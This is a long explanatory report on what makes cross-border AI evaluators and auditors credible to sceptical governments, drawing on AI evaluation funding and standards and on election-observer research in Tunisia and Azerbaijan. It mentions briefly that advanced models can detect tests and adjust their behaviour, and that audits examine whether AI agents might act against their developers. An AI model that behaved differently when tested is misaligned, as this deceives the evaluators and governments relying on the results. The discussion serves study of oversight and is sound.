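# What makes cross-border AI evaluators and auditors credible to sceptical governments

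## Who tests AI across borders, who pays, and why governments doubt them

AI evaluators and auditors are organisations that test AI models, or check the companies that build them, and report their findings to people who cannot check for themselves. Much of this work crosses borders, because companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest general-purpose models while people use them nearly everywhere. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer and must govern models made elsewhere by companies they can neither license nor tax. Only the European Union imposes a binding evaluation duty on developers, and almost no evaluation body in the sample has the power to act on its findings.

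Most governments therefore depend on tests that someone else, often from another country, designed, ran or paid for. A sceptical government, meaning one that doubts the foreign evaluator's competence or suspects its motives or funders, has to decide how much to trust the results.

### Evaluations, audits and detection services

An evaluation tests an AI model to measure what it can do, how it fails and what risks it carries. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, compared the hacking skills of closed models with those of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

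An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims and practices, usually with access to non-public information. It produces an opinion on whether the claims hold, with a stated degree of confidence. A recent example that comes close is the Frontier Risk Report, in which the American non-profit METR assessed whether AI agents working inside AI companies might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Why donate?* describes the report as a pilot.

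A detection service judges whether AI made or altered an image, recording or text. For instance, the human-rights group WITNESS set up a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, where journalists and fact-checkers can send a suspicious recording to forensic specialists for an opinion.

A doubtful government can download an open-weight model and repeat the evaluation, and it can send a disputed recording to a second laboratory. But it usually has to take an auditor's word, because the evidence behind an audit is confidential.

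### Who does the work and who pays

Taxpayers fund the state institutes. Britain's institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models for the US government. Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Nine countries and the European Union work on shared methods through the network, according to NAAIMES (2026).

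Government funding does not guarantee an evaluator access to models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the British institute cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until US officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason given: "because they're American companies". Anthropic then limited the institute's access to its new model Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which also cites President Trump's view that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. The administration had dropped the request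 by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. Better British testing would not have answered the stated objection, which was about who would test first.

The best-known non-profits rely mainly on philanthropy. METR lists the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences among its donors. It has taken no money from AI companies, although it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. It also refuses gifts from employees of leading AI companies, a stricter rule than its earlier one. METR's founder had said in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such gifts if they came from people below the senior decision-makers and made up less than half its funding.

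METR gets some of its income from governments. The British institute donates to it, and the European AI Office pays it for technical assistance. The Chinese government may not see an American non-profit with British and EU money as very independent of governments.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, announced the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported. AVERI develops methods and standards for audits and plans to run some pilot audits itself. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists donors that include the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, an AI insurance business, and several current non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. No donor supplies a majority of its funding. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have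 also offered free credits for using their models.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also funds other organisations. Epoch AI's *Funders* records a $22.7 million grant from it in October 2026 to the research group, which measures AI progress. It is a principal supporter of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, which secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). An official looking for a single American funder behind several separate organisations would easily find one, though this does not prove that a donor steers any result.

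Developers pay for most third-party audits of algorithms today, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* Even some non-profits accept such payment in part. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment and declines payment from others. It discloses which companies pay and never lets funding depend on the result. Commercial firms can also have official endorsement. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* announced an agreement for Scale AI, an American AI data company, to test developers' models in partnership with CAISI's predecessor.

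Developers' influence goes beyond payment. When an assessment needs non-public information, they can also substantially affect its timing, scope and publication, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and suggests that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, would get started. This would separate evaluators' fees from individual jobs and make evaluators less dependent on any one company. A foreign government might still have doubts, because the whole fund would come from the industry being tested.

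### What proposed standards require of an independent evaluator

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (2025), is the evaluators' own baseline. Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren, Charles Foster and colleagues wrote it for the AI Evaluator Forum, whose launch event featured speakers from METR, AVERI, SecureBio, RAND and the research organisation Transluce. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its conditions. The evaluator needs at least open-ended access to query the model, and ideally access to the model's internal workings. It also needs enough computing power and time to explore and repeat tests, and control over scope, methods and how results are presented. It must be open about its methods.

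SecureBio, for example, asks for versions of a model without safety filters, so that it can see what the model could do if somebody got round them. Developers see its report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. Brundage, whose colleagues at AVERI helped to write AEF-1, calls it an early "bronze standard".

The "Frontier AI Auditing" paper is more ambitious. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and observe a cooling-off period when moving between industry and audit jobs in either direction. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell the reader how much an audit takes on trust:

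- AAL-1 is the peak of current practice. Auditors lean heavily on what the company tells them and mainly speak to the properties of a particular system.
- AAL-2 brings more non-public information, less reliance on company statements and a view of risks across the whole company. The paper sets it as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At the top level an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

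Ghanem and Al-Bander, writing about audits of AI agents, score who controls the auditor from 0 to 3. Self-review scores 0, review by a second team in the same reporting line scores 1, and review by a separate organisation paid by the audited party scores 2. An auditor scores 3 only if it has enforceable access rights and a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays it. Two further scores cover whether the auditor and the audited system share components, such as an underlying model, and whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. An audit therefore gets 0 if the auditor uses the audited company's model to read logs that the audited agent wrote about itself, even if the auditor is the regulator's own.

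They also calculate how much better control would improve an audit. In the worst case, with the other two scores at their maximum, an audit finds and reports 51.6% of missed faults if the team is internal, 77.3% if it is an outside firm paid by the audited party, and 85.9% if a regulator appoints it. The two researchers assumed the reporting probabilities behind these figures, and they say plainly that nobody measured them on a real system.

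This scale has a gap in cross-border cases because it measures the auditor's independence from the company but not from governments. An auditor appointed by the US government to examine an American developer could score 3 for control, but that would not reassure a government that distrusts Washington. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors must be free from both political and commercial influence, but most of their specific safeguards address commercial influence.

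### What a government may suspect

The simplest doubt is about competence. Adan and colleagues distinguish an evaluation's technical rigour from its fit with the setting it claims to inform, and a foreign evaluator's work may be rigorous but fit the setting poorly. For example, a model that refuses dangerous requests in English may answer them in Kiswahili. Technical skill also has limits. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues note in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) that advanced models are increasingly able to detect a test and adjust their behaviour.

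A government may accept that an evaluator is competent and still expect it to favour its sponsor, by treating the sponsor's products leniently or a rival's harshly. It may also worry about commercial advantage, because a published ranking of models can move customers from one country's companies to another's, whatever the evaluator intended.

Both sides also worry about spying. The developer fears that its model's weights (the parameters that make the model work) will be stolen, while the evaluator fears that its secret test questions will leak into training. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a technical solution that uses a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read. Both sides check a signed fingerprint of the software running in the enclave, then send it their secret material in encrypted form. Code runs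 only after both approve it. The evaluator receives summary scores, and the enclave then shuts down. Singapore's institute used this set-up to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private questions about content harmful in Singapore's context.

The protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding. In this pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, which used Nvidia hardware, and half of the paper's authors work at Google. Singapore was apparently comfortable with that, but a government worried about American companies would have to trust at least two of them.

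The Singapore test also bears on the last doubt, about imposed values. Adan and colleagues define design authority as control over what counts as harm, which measures to use and how to score an answer. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access on which the test depends. Singapore wrote its own questions but used somebody else's machines. A government that had no say in the questions could reasonably object that a foreign "safety" score measures obedience to foreign norms about speech, religion or politics.

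### What a verdict is worth to a doubter

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much these suspicions cost. Suppose a government thinks a model 60% likely to be safe. An evaluator clears 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. If it clears this model, the chance that the model is safe becomes

(0.60 × 0.95) ÷ (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20) = 0.57 ÷ 0.65, or about 88%.

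Now suppose the government thinks there is an even chance that the evaluator clears every model. It then expects the evaluator to clear 97.5% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones, so the same verdict raises its confidence that the model is safe to only about 71%. If it is sure that the evaluator clears every model, its confidence stays at 60%. The table adds some other suspicions, all with the same starting point. The figures are illustrative.

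| What the government believes about the evaluator | Chance the model is safe after a pass | Chance the model is safe after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and able (the rates above) | 88% | 9% |
| Honest but weak: clears 95% of safe and 80% of unsafe models | 64% | 27% |
| Equally likely to be honest and able or to clear everything | 71% | 9% |
| Certain to clear everything | 60% | Never happens |
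| Equally likely to be honest and able or to fail every foreign model | 88% | 47% |
| Certain to fail every foreign model | Never happens | 60% |

A tester that will fail every foreign model is as uninformative as one that will pass every model. Incompetence also makes a tester's results less informative. A pass from the weak evaluator raises the government's confidence by only four points, even though nobody suspects that evaluator of bias.

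If a government partly suspects that an evaluator is a rubber stamp, it can still give a failing result full weight, because a rubber stamp would never fail a model. A pass, however, raises the government's suspicion from 50% to about 61%. The reverse holds for a tester suspected of hostility, where a pass gets full weight and a single fail raises the suspicion from 50% to about 74%. Evaluators can therefore lose credibility by reporting accurately, if a biased evaluator would have reported the same results.

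The usual remedies address different parts of this calculation. Methodological transparency means publishing enough data, code and procedure for a distrustful outsider to repeat or challenge a result, which lets the government estimate the clearance rates itself. Independent funding is supposed to make the rubber stamp less likely. Capacity-building gives the government people and tools to run its own tests, so it doesn't have to guess about someone else's. Reciprocity means that the inspecting side accepts comparable inspection, which gives it a reason to behave as it would like others to behave.

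### Belief, acceptance and three audiences

A government may also reject a verdict because it is true and damaging, though it will not say so in public. A failed model could lose a national company its export customers, or embarrass a minister who has already bought it for the health service. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe the same incentive in companies, where a documented risk that nobody has fixed can do more damage than one that nobody ever acknowledged. Such a government has good reason to complain of bias or incompetence instead, and outsiders cannot tell from the complaint alone whether it is sincere. One partial check is to ask the government which evaluator it would accept, since a sincere sceptic should be able to describe one.

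An evaluator's credibility also depends on the audience. When the British institute publishes a result about a Chinese model, the Chinese government may treat it as an accusation, Chinese citizens may not hear of it, and a third government may use it to decide what to buy. The third government has less to lose from an unwelcome finding, so it may accept a report that the Chinese government rejects. Citizens' trust matters where public opinion puts pressure on a government, but it is not a reliable sign that the government accepts the result.

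Surveys mostly cover citizens rather than governments. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the US public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. That result doesn't show whether any government would believe a foreign auditor. Studies of election observers, an older source of evidence on how people receive a foreigner's verdict, have also mostly surveyed citizens.

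## Which election observers Tunisians believed in 2014

International election observers are teams that governments, international organisations or non-profits send to watch another country's election. Long missions follow the campaign, the media and the body that runs the vote. On election day the observers watch the voting and the count, and within a few days they usually publish a statement on whether the election was free and fair. They attended close to 85% of the world's elections in 2004, according to a figure that Benstead, Kao and Lust (2020) cite in *Does It Matter What Observers Say?*

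Governments invite observers partly to impress foreigners, because some donors make aid and diplomatic support depend on acceptable elections. An invitation may also reassure people at home, who may reason that a government planning to cheat would not ask outsiders to watch, or that observers make cheating harder. One goal of a declaration endorsed by forty-two observer organisations is to "promote public confidence, as warranted".

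Comparisons between countries can't easily show whether observers achieve this. Observers often go where people already doubt the elections, as the political science blog Good Authority points out, so low trust may be the reason for a mission rather than its result. Brancati (2014), in *Building Confidence in Elections*, avoided this problem with a field experiment during Kosovo's municipal elections of 2009 and 2010. She varied how much people knew about the monitors' responsibilities. Those who knew more thought the elections were freer and fairer, and gave the monitors some of the credit, but they were no more likely to vote. The information covered only European observers, so the experiment could not show whether observers from another sponsor would have reassured people as much.

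### Five sponsors, one election

Tunisia's 2014 presidential election let researchers compare the credibility of observers with different sponsors, because the observers reached the same conclusion. A revolution had removed the country's long-ruling president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, in 2011. In the runoff on 21 December 2014, Beji Caid Essebsi, an official from the Ben Ali era, beat the transitional president, Moncef Marzouki, with 56% of the vote. Many foreign and Tunisian groups observed the election and agreed that it met international standards despite modest flaws, such as illegal campaigning outside polling stations.

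For *Who's There?*, Bush and Prather (2018) ran an experiment within a nationally representative survey during the two weeks after the runoff. Local interviewers questioned 1,107 adults face to face, and the main analysis includes 1,020 of them. They rolled dice to assign each person to one of six groups, including a control group that heard nothing about observers.

Interviewers told everyone else that observers had monitored the election "after receiving an invitation from the Tunisian government". They said the observers had followed the political situation before and during the election and had stationed themselves around the country to watch the voting and counting. They also said the observers planned to check the election against standards for free and fair elections, and to report manipulation, partisan interference, intimidation and fraud. Only the observers' sponsor differed between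 groups: American organisations, the European Union, the Arab League, the African Union or Tunisian organisations. At the end of the interview, 79% of these respondents correctly recalled which sponsor they had heard about.

The interviewers did not say what the observers had concluded, so the experiment measured what people infer from learning that a particular outsider was watching. The closest equivalent in AI is an announcement that a named institute has tested a model, made before anyone has seen the results.

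Straight afterwards, respondents answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the results and whether the results reflected the will of the people. Bush and Prather counted each respondent's yeses to get a credibility score from 0 to 2. Respondents who had heard about observers then rated those observers' ability to detect fraud on a four-point scale. They also said whether they thought the observers preferred one party or supported the democratic process whatever the outcome.

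### Only the Arab League raised trust

On average, hearing about observers made no difference to the election's credibility, with an estimated effect of zero to two decimal places. Credibility rose only when people heard about observers from the Arab League.

| Observers | Effect on credibility, compared with hearing nothing | Arab League compared with this group: p-value | The same, corrected for multiple comparisons |
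|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | – | 0.069 | 0.073 |
| American organisations | −0.18 | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| European Union | −0.02 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Tunisian organisations | −0.04 | 0.060 | 0.073 |
| African Union | −0.32 | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| Arab League | +0.50 | – | – |

The effects are coefficients from a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a higher credibility score change. A coefficient of 0.50 means that hearing about the Arab League multiplied those odds by about 1.65, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 (a very slight fall) to 2.8. Supporting the winning candidate multiplied the odds by about ten.

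The main comparison, between people who heard about the Arab League and the control group, gives weak evidence of an effect. If hearing about the Arab League had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. The evidence that the Arab League did better than American observers is stronger (p = 0.019). Part of the gap between those two arises because the American estimate is slightly below zero. Bush and Prather suggest that mentioning an unconvincing observer may remind people of fraud without reassuring them. However, chance could explain each of the negative estimates.

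The effect was also concentrated among people who had not supported Essebsi. His supporters were already almost certain that the election was credible, so observers could do little to persuade them. The others had more doubts, and information about the Arab League reduced those doubts. Tunisia was still a fairly easy case overall, because 75% of the control group had answered yes to both questions.

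### Why the Arab League?

The Arab League's election observation missions, including the one to Tunisia, had no legal framework or standard method, were small, and stayed only a few days. Bush and Prather note that the international community typically regards the League's observers as low quality, and other scholars leave the League off their lists of reputable observers. They do not, however, class it with the "zombie" observers that authoritarian states use to legitimise flawed elections.

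Bush and Prather argue that observers raise an election's credibility only if people think they are both able to find fraud and neutral between the parties. An able observer who favours the government may ignore fraud, and a neutral one who cannot find fraud will not deter it.

Of the Tunisians surveyed, 79% called election observers in general capable, 78% called them neutral and 66% said both. They thought Arab League observers were more capable than American or Tunisian ones, and about as capable as the European Union's. They also thought Arab League observers were less biased than American ones, though that difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.07). They considered African Union observers at least as neutral as the Arab League's but less capable, and hearing about African Union observers did not raise trust in the election.

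The European Union fits the theory less well. Tunisians were somewhat more likely to think the Arab League both capable and neutral than to think the same of it, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274). Five sponsors are also few for testing a theory with two conditions.

Bush and Prather checked whether perceptions of the observers could account for the Arab League's advantage over the other four sponsors. On their figures, these perceptions account for roughly two-fifths of it. They warn that this part of the analysis is only correlational, because they did not randomly assign the perceptions. The order of the questions is another reason for caution, because people rated the observers just after judging the election. Someone who had called the election credible may have rated its observers generously to match.

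The survey had no question about why people thought an observer capable or neutral, so Bush and Prather infer the reasons from what Tunisians knew about the sponsors. Few people knew much about the missions themselves, and in an earlier round of the survey only 33% had heard anything about observers' evaluations. Arab states share Tunisia's language, main religion and some of its colonial history, which suggests that their observers would understand what they saw. Several are also rich enough to pay for a proper mission.

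The Arab League was probably neutral because its members disagreed. Saudi Arabia supported secularists in the region, Qatar supported Islamists, and Kuwait and Oman backed neither, so the League had no obvious favourite. By contrast, Tunisians generally thought that the United States and the European Union preferred pro-Western or secular parties.

The survey gives little support for the simpler explanation that people believe observers from places they like. About 80% of Tunisians viewed the European Union favourably, against 63% for Arab states and 62% for the United States. In a separate 2013 survey, only 19% had much confidence in the Arab League. Shared identity doesn't explain the result either, because Tunisians presumably identified most with Tunisian observers, who did not make the election more credible.

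Tunisians considered local observers no more capable than American ones and among the more biased, even though local groups spoke the language and had many observers. Mourakiboun alone had sent about 4,000 to the parliamentary election two months earlier. This is relevant to capacity-building, the remedy that gives a country its own evaluators, because a domestic evaluator may understand the setting and still look like a party to the dispute.

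### When observers give a verdict

Bush and Prather (2017), in *The Promise and Limits of Election Observers in Building Election Credibility*, tested the effect of hearing observers' conclusions after Tunisia's October 2014 parliamentary election. The secular party Nidaa Tounes had won the most seats, and the Islamist party Ennahda had come second. Interviewers described a positive observer report to 353 people and a negative one to 409, and told 218 nothing about observers, according to Agnihotri's policy brief, *Election Observers and Perceptions of Electoral Credibility*.

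Both versions used points from real reports. The positive one praised the election's legal basis and its clean, lively campaigns. The negative one criticised improper campaign money and mentioned allegations of vote buying. Respondents also received a flyer with the observers' national flag and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

People who heard the positive report rated the election about 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 3.1 for those who heard the negative one (p = 0.08). Neither group differed significantly from people who had heard no report. Voting for the winner was associated with a difference of about 0.5, five times the gap between the two groups.

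The negative report had a clear effect only on Ennahda's voters, whose rating of the election fell by 0.38 points (p = 0.05). The positive report did not reassure them or anyone else. One possible reason is that these voters, whose party had lost, were less sure of their opinion, so new evidence moved them further, as Bayesian updating would predict. Another is motivated reasoning, in which people accept only the evidence that suits their side. Bush and Prather could not distinguish between these explanations because they had not measured what people believed beforehand. It made no difference whether the report came from American or Tunisian observers, whom respondents considered about equally capable and biased.

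Benstead and colleagues question the first explanation, since the winners' supporters need not have been more certain than the losers'. They ran a similar experiment in Tunisia seven months after an election and in Jordan fifteen months after one, using statements by the Carter Center, an American non-profit. On average, the statements had no effect in either country. In Jordan, they found evidence that the statements backfired, making people who disagreed with them hold their views more strongly. They found nothing significant in Tunisia, so any effect of the 2014 reports may have been short-lived. They link the difference between the countries to Jordanians' greater suspicion of the West.

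### Georgia, the United States and the book's reviewers

In *Monitors and Meddlers* (2022), Bush and Prather extended the work to Georgia's 2018 presidential election and to American elections in 2016, 2018 and 2020. In all three countries, telling people that international monitors were present did not by itself raise trust. Positive reports raised trust in Tunisia and the United States compared with negative ones, but the effect was fairly modest. Positive reports did not raise trust in Georgia, and may have lowered it among some voters.

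The theory about capable and neutral observers had more support. The book's chapter *Intervener Identity* reports that such observers made the election more credible in Tunisia and the United States. In Georgia, where most people were unusually sure what to think of the election, they did so only among people who were uncertain, which makes the Georgian result weaker support for the theory.

Three political scientists reviewed the book in a published exchange, Weeks, Daxecker and colleagues (2025), *Roundtable Review 16-30*. They admired the surveys but raised several objections:

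- **Local politicians are missing.** Ursula Daxecker argues that citizens often learn what observers found from party leaders, who choose what to repeat and how to describe it. The book may therefore overestimate the direct influence of foreigners. Bush and Prather agree that they did not test this, and propose an experiment in which a politician from the respondent's own party or a rival party passes on the report.
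- **A correct result can follow an unfair campaign.** Daniela Donno points out that people may think the votes were counted properly although the government controlled the media and the money. Bush and Prather reply that their question about the will of the people was meant to cover this. In practice, people gave very similar answers to both of their questions.
- **Some comparisons are not experimental.** Inken von Borzyskowski notes that researchers can randomly assign information but not party loyalty, so the contrast between winners and losers may reflect other differences between them. She also finds some predictions vague, and says that registering them in advance would have made them clearer. Bush and Prather did not respond on registration. They did say that cheaper online surveys would allow larger samples and more detailed tests.
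- **Nobody knows where the perceptions come from.** Donno asks whether the size of a mission or a record of criticising governments affects how people see it. Von Borzyskowski asks whether the Arab League benefited from its capability, its local reputation, a shared religion or simply being nearby. Bush and Prather accept that they did not test these origins. They suggest looking at individual observers too, because a foreign mission can include people who share the language and culture of the country it visits.

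Daxecker's objection matters most for AI because few people will read a technical evaluation of a model. A minister will probably hear about it from an adviser, a regulator or the company selling the model. *When Do Voters See Fraud?*, a later study of Malawi and Kenya, found that election officials and party agents at the polling station, as well as non-partisan observers, affected how reliable voters thought the vote was.

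### From voters to governments

All the Tunisian evidence concerns what citizens believed in the weeks or months after an election. The government had already invited the observers, who had endorsed the vote. No official had to accept an unwelcome finding or give anything up because of one. Bush and Prather say that local elites may see observers differently from ordinary citizens.

One experiment has included officials. Özkaraca and Pratt (2026), in *Blaming the Refs*, described an imaginary disputed election in Kenya to about 1,000 Kenyan citizens and about 200 current and former American foreign policy officials, who took part in a simulated meeting of the US National Security Council. A critical report by observers lowered both groups' opinion of the election. Among the Kenyans, a report from the European Union lowered it about as much as one from the African Union, so a nearby sponsor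 is not always more persuasive.

The Kenyan government responded by either attacking the observers' credibility or citing a friendlier observer. Neither tactic changed the Kenyans' average opinion, but both partly restored the American officials' view of the election. Officials may therefore be easier than citizens to talk out of a critical finding, at least when they know the country less well. However, these officials were deciding how to treat another country's government. A government has a stronger motive to reject a bad report about itself or its own country's AI company.

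The finding that applies most readily to AI is that observers can do professional work without being believed locally. An evaluator could meet every condition in AEF-1, the evaluators' own baseline, and still persuade a sceptical government less than a weaker body with a more acceptable sponsor. Better methods would not necessarily help, because Tunisians seem to have judged observers by who sent them. Officials might judge an unfamiliar testing institute the same way, although they have staff who could examine its methods if it published them.

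The Arab League's apparent advantage also suggests that observers can look independent while answering to governments, if those governments disagree about who should win, as the League's members did. Nobody has tested this with AI evaluators, but one with sponsors on several sides might look more neutral to a doubtful government than a non-profit with donors from a single country, even if those donors never interfere.

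Agnihotri, like Bush and Prather, recommends building up the skills of organisations that local people already trust. For AI, that could mean training and equipping a regional testing body instead of trying to improve the reputation of an American or British one. The risk is that a trusted but weak evaluator might raise confidence in an unsafe model. The Tunisian experiment could not measure this risk because every observer group agreed that the 2014 election was sound, so the Arab League was adding to confidence that the election deserved. Bush and Prather leave open whether the League could also have raised trust in a deeply flawed election while better observers objected.

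Researchers could adapt the Tunisian design to find out. They could give procurement officials in several countries the same evaluation of the same model, randomly vary the institute named on the cover, and ask whether they would buy the model. Some officials would need to receive a failing result for a model their government wants, since the experiment with five sponsors included no verdicts.

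## Rival observers at Azerbaijan's 2020 election

Every observer group endorsed Tunisia's 2014 election, so Tunisians did not have to choose which to believe. Ten domestic and international organisations observed Azerbaijan's early parliamentary election on 9 February 2020, but some praised the vote while others condemned it.

### Three verdicts on the same vote

The Azerbaijani government invited the Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), which observes elections for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The OSCE's members include the United States, Russia and Azerbaijan. ODIHR set up its mission in Baku a month before the vote and sent 26 long-term observers around the country a week later. By election day, short-term observers and two parliamentary delegations had brought the joint mission to 356 people. They watched voting at 1,296 polling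 stations and counting at 119.

ODIHR concluded in its final report, *Republic of Azerbaijan, Early Parliamentary Elections, 9 February 2020* (2020), that restrictive laws and the political environment had prevented genuine competition. Its observers saw ballot-box stuffing and gave negative ratings to more than half of the vote counts they watched. Of the 82 sitting members who stood again, 81 won. ODIHR also praised the election commission for meeting its deadlines and trying to be open.

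The Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a Russian-led organisation of post-Soviet countries that includes Azerbaijan, sent 252 observers. Its head of mission, Viktor Guminsky, called the elections "competitive, open, free and consistent with the principles of democratic elections", according to IPA CIS's *CIS Observer Mission Summarized Results of Monitoring of Parliamentary Elections in Azerbaijan* (2020). The CIS's final report was ten pages long.

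A third organisation, GUAM, is named after its members, Georgia, Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Moldova. Its observers visited seven polling stations, all in Baku. They declared that the election complied with international standards, including those of the OSCE and the Council of Europe, although observers from both of those bodies had just found that it did not.

Governments readily chose a verdict to cite. President Ilham Aliyev met Guminsky the day after the vote and thanked the CIS observers, according to the President of Azerbaijan's *Ilham Aliyev received head of CIS observation mission* (2020). Britain's Foreign & Commonwealth Office expressed disappointment and cited the OSCE in *Azerbaijan parliamentary elections 2020*. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, relied on the same findings in *Azerbaijan* (2020). These public positions don't show how far officials had weighed the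 evidence.

An Azerbaijani observer group was also critical. The *Final Report of the Election Monitoring and Democracy Studies Center* (EMDS) found no improvement in freedom of assembly, association or expression.

### How a low-quality observer works

Political scientists call an international observer low-quality if it is neither willing nor able to report fraud. Such observers are also called "zombie" or "shadow" observers. A typical mission is a few people who come only for election day. They visit few polling stations, or none, and do not check the official result against their own sample of counts. They praise the election early, sometimes before the polls close, and often publish no final report.

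Such groups often have official-sounding names, and some recruit former politicians to add status. Voters may therefore take them for serious observers, although the government that invites them usually knows they are not. At Cambodia's 2018 election, for example, the main opposition party could not compete, and the United Nations and the European Union refused to observe. *Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the government instead hosted members of European populist parties, one of whom said he knew nothing about the opposition, and presented them as "EU observers".

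The CIS mission in Azerbaijan shows some of these signs. Guminsky was already praising the election commission's work on the morning of the vote, according to Azernews' *Head of CIS observer mission* (2020). AZERTAC's *CIS observer hails high-level organization of parliamentary elections in Azerbaijan* reported another CIS official as saying that the authorities had organised the elections "at the highest level" and that his group would visit the polling stations.

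But the mission was large and long-running. It started work on 19 January and had almost as many observers as ODIHR, which supplied 271 of the joint mission's 356. The Council of Europe's parliamentary delegation, which reached the critical verdict, was in the country only from 7 to 10 February, according to PACE, though it could draw on ODIHR's longer work. A government therefore can't tell good observers from bad ones by headcount or length of stay alone.

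Researchers who wanted to count low-quality observers needed a rule that they could apply to every group. They recorded which international observers attended 1,067 national elections between 2000 and 2020, leaving out long-established rich democracies, and found 141 observer organisations. They then used two separate tests of quality:

- **Signature.** An organisation counted as low-quality if it had not signed the Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation, a voluntary code with 54 signatories. This covered 107 of the 141.
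- **Reports.** An organisation counted as low-quality if more than half of its final reports were missing or shorter than three pages. This covered 113, including 14 that had signed the declaration. High-quality observers' reports averaged 43 pages.

Both tests sometimes give the wrong result. A competent group that observes one election may never have heard of the declaration. The parliamentary forum of the Southern African Development Community (SADC) has signed it but often avoids mentioning serious irregularities. A group that publishes no report may still have written one. The Economic Community of West African States says it writes detailed reports, but its member governments usually do not let it release them.

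Observers classed as low-quality by the signature test attended about 23% of the elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020. The number of elections with high-quality observers stayed fairly stable, and by the end of the period both kinds attended about the same number of elections.

Officials could apply similar tests to AI evaluators by checking whether an evaluator has adopted a baseline such as AEF-1 and whether it usually publishes its reports. The 14 signatories with missing or very short reports suggest that a publication record is harder to fake than the adoption of a baseline. However, an evaluator may have to keep a report confidential to protect a developer's secrets.

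### Which governments invite them

Azerbaijan hosted election observers from a few Western organisations in 1998 and 2000, added the CIS in 2003, and had more than 20 observer groups by 2013, according to Morrison and colleagues. The CIS also endorsed the country's 2024 presidential election, as IPA CIS's *CIS Observer Mission Recognized Elections of President of Azerbaijan as Free* (2024) records.

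The usual explanation, that governments planning to cheat invite friendly observers to reassure the public, fits only some cases. Democratic South Africa and authoritarian Zimbabwe have both hosted SADC observers, and Ukraine and Uzbekistan have both hosted observers from the CIS.

In the data on 1,067 elections, a country's foreign ties predict whether it hosts low-quality observers more consistently than its own political system does. With other factors held at their averages, a country that exports nothing to Russia has a 42% chance of hosting at least one, compared with 60% for a country that sends a quarter of its exports there.

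Countries that belong to authoritarian regional organisations are also more likely to host low-quality observers. The researchers scored each country's fellow members on an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. The chance of hosting a low-quality observer is about 58% for a country whose fellow members average 0.2, and 37% for one whose fellow members average 0.6. Russian influence may again explain part of this, because on the signature test the relationship is no longer statistically significant once the model includes the number of organisations a country shares with Russia.

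Partial democracies were more likely to host low-quality observers than full democracies or the harshest autocracies. The host's level of democracy was a significant predictor of this in four of six models that used the signature test and in none that used the report test.

Russia has promoted rival election observers since the early 2000s, when protesters in several post-Soviet countries brought down governments after the OSCE had criticised their elections. A government may invite Russian-backed observers to please Moscow, which can offer investment or weapons, or because its leaders have seen allies do the same. The data cannot separate these motives. Some regional bodies also expect members to invite their missions. The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa, for instance, describes hosting its observers as a sign of solidarity.

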